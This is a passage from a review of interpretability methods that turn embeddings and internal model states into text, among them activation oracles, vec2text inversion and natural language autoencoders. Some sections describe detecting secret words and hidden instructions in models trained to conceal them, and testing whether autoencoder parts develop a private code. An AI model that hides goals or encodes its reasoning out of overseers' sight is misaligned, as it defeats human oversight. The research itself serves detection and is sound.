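PaLM 2's original training data probably also included text about most of the real films. If a vector contains enough to identify *Forrest Gump*, the language model can supply the rest of the plot from that training. The description would be true of the film but wouldn't show that the vector contained the plot.

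The researchers trained a second version of ELM to describe users' tastes from vectors based only on their film ratings. Cosines between such vectors can depend on an arbitrary rescaling, but the rescaling needn't harm ELM, because its adapter can learn to undo it.

### Describing blank areas on a map of papers

In *SemCSE-Multi*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) directly tested whether descriptions depend on the vector. They trained an encoder on 37,786 abstracts from invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new ecosystems. The encoder gives each abstract several vectors, one for each aspect, such as the species or the hypothesis. A small network converts one of these vectors into five input vectors for an unchanged Llama 3 8B, which writes a sentence about that aspect.

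The table compares the right vector with three alternatives by the perplexity of the correct summary. A perplexity of 5 means that Llama's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

| Aspect | Right vector | Vector recovered from a map position | Another paper's vector | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (general) | 5.9 | 8.2 | 22.5 | 53.9 |
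| Ecosystem | 5.4 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 47.0 |
| Species | 5.0 | 5.9 | 13.9 | 37.9 |
| Recommendation | 13.1 | 17.8 | 27.1 | 65.5 |

The right vector gave by far the lowest perplexity, so Llama uses its content. But a wrong vector, taken from another paper, was also much better than none. For hypotheses, it gave 39% of the right vector's reduction in log perplexity, presumably because it was enough to bring out the style and vocabulary of such summaries. Comparing the right vector only with no vector would have made the whole reduction look like an effect of content.

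The map positions come from t-SNE, which places similar papers near each other in two dimensions. If a user picks a blank spot, the method searches for a vector that t-SNE would put there and has Llama describe it. To test this, Brinner and Zarrieß placed a paper on the map, removed it, and tried to recover its summary from the position alone. Perplexity rose only a little. However, every position they tested had just held a real paper, so the result is weak evidence about the wide gaps between groups of papers.

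### Scoring a vector against named concepts

Describing vectors without generating text rules out invented details. In *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, Simhi and Markovitch (2022) ran the names of Wikipedia categories through an encoder and described each text by the categories whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to its own. For "This is now a very contagious virus", the top three were viruses, disease outbreaks and virus taxonomy. The list of categories can be coarse, with 37 at the top level, or much finer in the subjects that matter to the user.

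They used a thought experiment to show why readable labels are not enough. Suppose someone labels each position in a vector with a random English word. People can read the labels, and a classifier that uses the renamed positions makes the same decisions as before, but the labels don't describe what the vector represents.

Simhi and Markovitch therefore tested whether people could predict a classifier's decisions from the concepts. The classifier sorted documents into two classes using their vectors. Three graduate students saw only the top three concepts for each document and chose a class. The classifier had misclassified about half of the documents in the test, so raters who always picked the true class would have agreed with it only about half the time.

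The majority choice agreed with the classifier on 85% and 80% of documents in two news collections, which suggests that the concepts reflected the vectors. Agreement was 65% in the other two collections. Each collection had at most 20 documents, so coin flips would reach 65% agreement more than a tenth of the time.

This method is a nearest-neighbour search over category names, so it has the weaknesses of cosine similarity. It also can't describe anything missing from the list. The researchers left out sentiment tasks because their categories didn't cover them.

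### Inserting internal states into a new prompt

An adapter may be unnecessary if a model describes its own internal states. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) took a state from Llama 2 70B and gave the same model a new prompt that asked it to summarise a message. They inserted the state at the third layer, in place of the message. Unlike most of Watkins's points, this vector came from the model itself, though usually from another layer. Patchscopes, published by Ghandeharioun and colleagues at about the same time, works similarly.

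One test used short stories about objects whose condition changes. The model had to choose between two possible conditions for an object, based on the internal state at the object's last mention. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. This matched a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

Chen and colleagues noticed that descriptions often ran on past the content of the state. If a state represents Mount Everest, the model may write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" because those words follow naturally. They therefore gave each word a relevancy score:

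P(word | earlier words, state inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no state inserted)

Suppose "tourist" has a probability of 40% with the state and 38% without it. Its score is 0.02, so the preceding words account for almost all of its probability. Scoring words this way would be a useful addition to Watkins's experiment. But a high score shows only that the state affected the word's probability, not that the word describes the state correctly.

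Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about internal states. An oracle starts as a copy of the source model, the one whose states it will describe. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a source state v to the oracle's own state h, after scaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

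The scaling prevents a very long vector from outweighing the rest of the prompt, as may have happened in GPT-J, but it also discards any information in the vector's length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the source model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose states it received. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer design that inserts states from every layer of the source model into the corresponding layers of the oracle.

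Karvonen and colleagues then tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but never used it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, against 52%. It achieved these results even though it had never received states from such models in training. However, it often guessed wrong, and it usually gave an answer even when its confidence was low.

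### Recovering the text behind a vector

A description can also be accurate because a vector preserves the original text. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues published vec2text, a method for recovering a text from an encoder's vector. A trained model produces a draft of the text, the encoder converts the draft into a vector, and the model uses the difference between this vector and the original to improve the draft. After repeated corrections, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

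Exact recovery is possible only if different texts have different vectors, so a high cosine between a sentence and its negation doesn't mean the encoder has lost the distinction. Recovery is less accurate for kinds of text that the inverting model wasn't trained on.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used inversion to question the evidence for methods that describe a model's internal states. Earlier studies had tested such methods with questions like which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues compared a model trained to read Llama 3's internal states with two versions of Llama 3 that received only text, one given the original and the other given text that an inverting model had recovered from the states.

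| What the answering model received | Average accuracy on six kinds of question |
|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.64 |
| The original text | 0.64 |
| Text recovered from the internal states | 0.64 |

The reader's success on these questions is therefore not evidence that it can detect anything in the source model beyond the text. If a state contains the words "United States", the reader can answer "dollar" from its own training. Patchscopes did worse, at 0.38, even though the researchers counted a question as correct if the right answer appeared in any of several attempts.

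### Facts that only the source model has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained a source model on biographies of these people and gave the reader model the source model's states for prompts about them. Because the people don't exist, the reader model could learn about them only from those states.

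In one version, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, and the trained reader got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, accuracy fell to 3%, so the reader had probably been guessing the country from the person's name. In a third version, both the people and their attributes were invented, and the reader scored zero on everything. This test may be too hard, since a model could detect that a food is unfamiliar and still be unable to produce a food name it has never seen.

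The reverse test is more damaging. Li and colleagues trained the reader on the invented biographies but used a source model that had never seen them, so a faithful reader should have found nothing. Averaged over the six attributes, the reader was right 27% of the time, compared with 24% when the source model had also learned the biographies. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the reader did no better when the source model had the facts, so its answers probably came from its own training.

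Karvonen and colleagues had more success with shuffled attributes and a more varied training set. For three open models, their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The oracles had not learned the biographies, so some of the information must have come from the states. But the source models answered more than 80% of the open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what those models had learned.

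### Reconstructing the vector from its description

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an invented explanation about memorable brand names.

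Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes a model's internal state without being given a question about it. An NLA has two parts, both built from copies of the source model. The verbaliser receives an internal state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and predicts the original state. The verbaliser gets a larger reward when the prediction is more accurate.

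Both parts first train on summaries of the source texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Without this initial training, some early runs produced garbled text from which the reconstructor could still recover the state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance that the NLA recovers:

1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance from the centroid)

This score is 0 if the reconstructor always predicts the centroid and 1 if its predictions are perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the released method scales both the state and the prediction to length one, so training rewards descriptions that lead to a high cosine between the two.

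The two parts could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning.

Many of the statements are nevertheless false. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true.

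*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. It trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model judged whether the NLAs' statements were true of the texts. The table also includes the post's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA.

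| NLA | Variance recovered | Statements judged true after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% about themes, 24% about details |

The Qwen NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed states almost as well as the other Qwen NLA, although nearly everything it wrote was false. The Opus NLA had the lowest reconstruction score but by far the most accurate descriptions. Reconstruction scores therefore can't show which of two NLAs writes more accurate descriptions.

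One reason may be that a few correct words provide most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. The final paragraph of each summary concerns that word, and an NLA that started from only this paragraph recovered 67% of the variance. False statements may also vary with the text in a regular way. If an NLA always called dogs "cats" and cats "dogs", the reconstructor could learn to reverse the labels.

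Training for reconstruction discourages default answers. In another experiment from the same post, every initial summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps, because a sentence that appears in every description takes up space without helping to identify the state. By the same reasoning, training would discourage an NLA from describing every vector as "a person who is a member of a group".

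Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify a state without describing it truthfully. A car's number plate, for example, identifies the car but doesn't indicate its colour. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports their argument, although the paraphrasing results show that NLA descriptions are not arbitrary labels.

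A more precise test changes one statement at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses a claim in the description and measures how much reconstruction suffers. If nothing changes, the reconstructor was not using the claim. But a large drop doesn't prove that the claim was true, because reconstruction can depend on wording whose content is false. The paper also corrects the cosine for chance:

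(cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the cosine at chance level. If it is 0.6, a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect reconstruction.

Researchers can also test whether the source model uses what a description mentions. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description of one state mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the real state. The model then ended the couplet with a mouse rhyme about half the time.

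In a second experiment, the researchers used a prompt that rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of this prompt made the model give odd numbers more often, and worked better than adding a random vector. The edited text didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so the effect can't come simply from making a word in the description more likely. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

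They used random vectors as a control only for this kind of intervention, not for the descriptions. Giving random vectors to the verbaliser would show how specific its descriptions are when there is nothing to describe. GPT-J mostly gave vague definitions of random points, but a model trained to always write several detailed paragraphs might invent details instead.

Vectors made by arithmetic are a less extreme test, since researchers have some idea what they should mean. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined states to form analogies, as one might subtract "France" from "Paris" and add "Italy". The descriptions mostly named the expected answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. The researchers also subtracted a model's states from those of copies that were each trained to hide a secret word. The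 NLA's descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most copies.

Another simple control is to swap the vectors. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps the same list of candidate concepts but replaces the source state, to test whether the ranking changes. Brinner and Zarrieß's test with another paper's vector is similar. Neither test can show that a description goes beyond the source text, because swapping the vectors also swaps the texts behind them.

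### What descriptions add to the source text

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for cases where a description is more useful than the text. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own states for that text, then asked it to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried.

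This answers part of Li and colleagues' objection, because the same model does worse with the text alone. It doesn't prove that Qwen's states explicitly contained the answers. The verbaliser is itself a trained language model, so it might detect an old-fashioned style in the state and infer the period from that. The advantage also depends on which model receives the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

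Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false statements by rewarding true statements about the text and penalizing false ones, but only during the last 50 training steps. Doing this for longer made the descriptions vague. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the source model's states.

With more training on reconstruction, descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because the verbaliser has limited space and fills it with the details that best identify the state, which may not be the ones a researcher wants.

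The hardest questions are about why a model acted as it did. In one test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after a misleading hint. The researchers removed the hint to see whether it had caused the error, then checked whether the NLA's description correctly indicated the hint's role. Neither training longer nor improving the method raised the score on this test. The researchers also cite a 2026 study in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

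Descriptions can still suggest causes to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.
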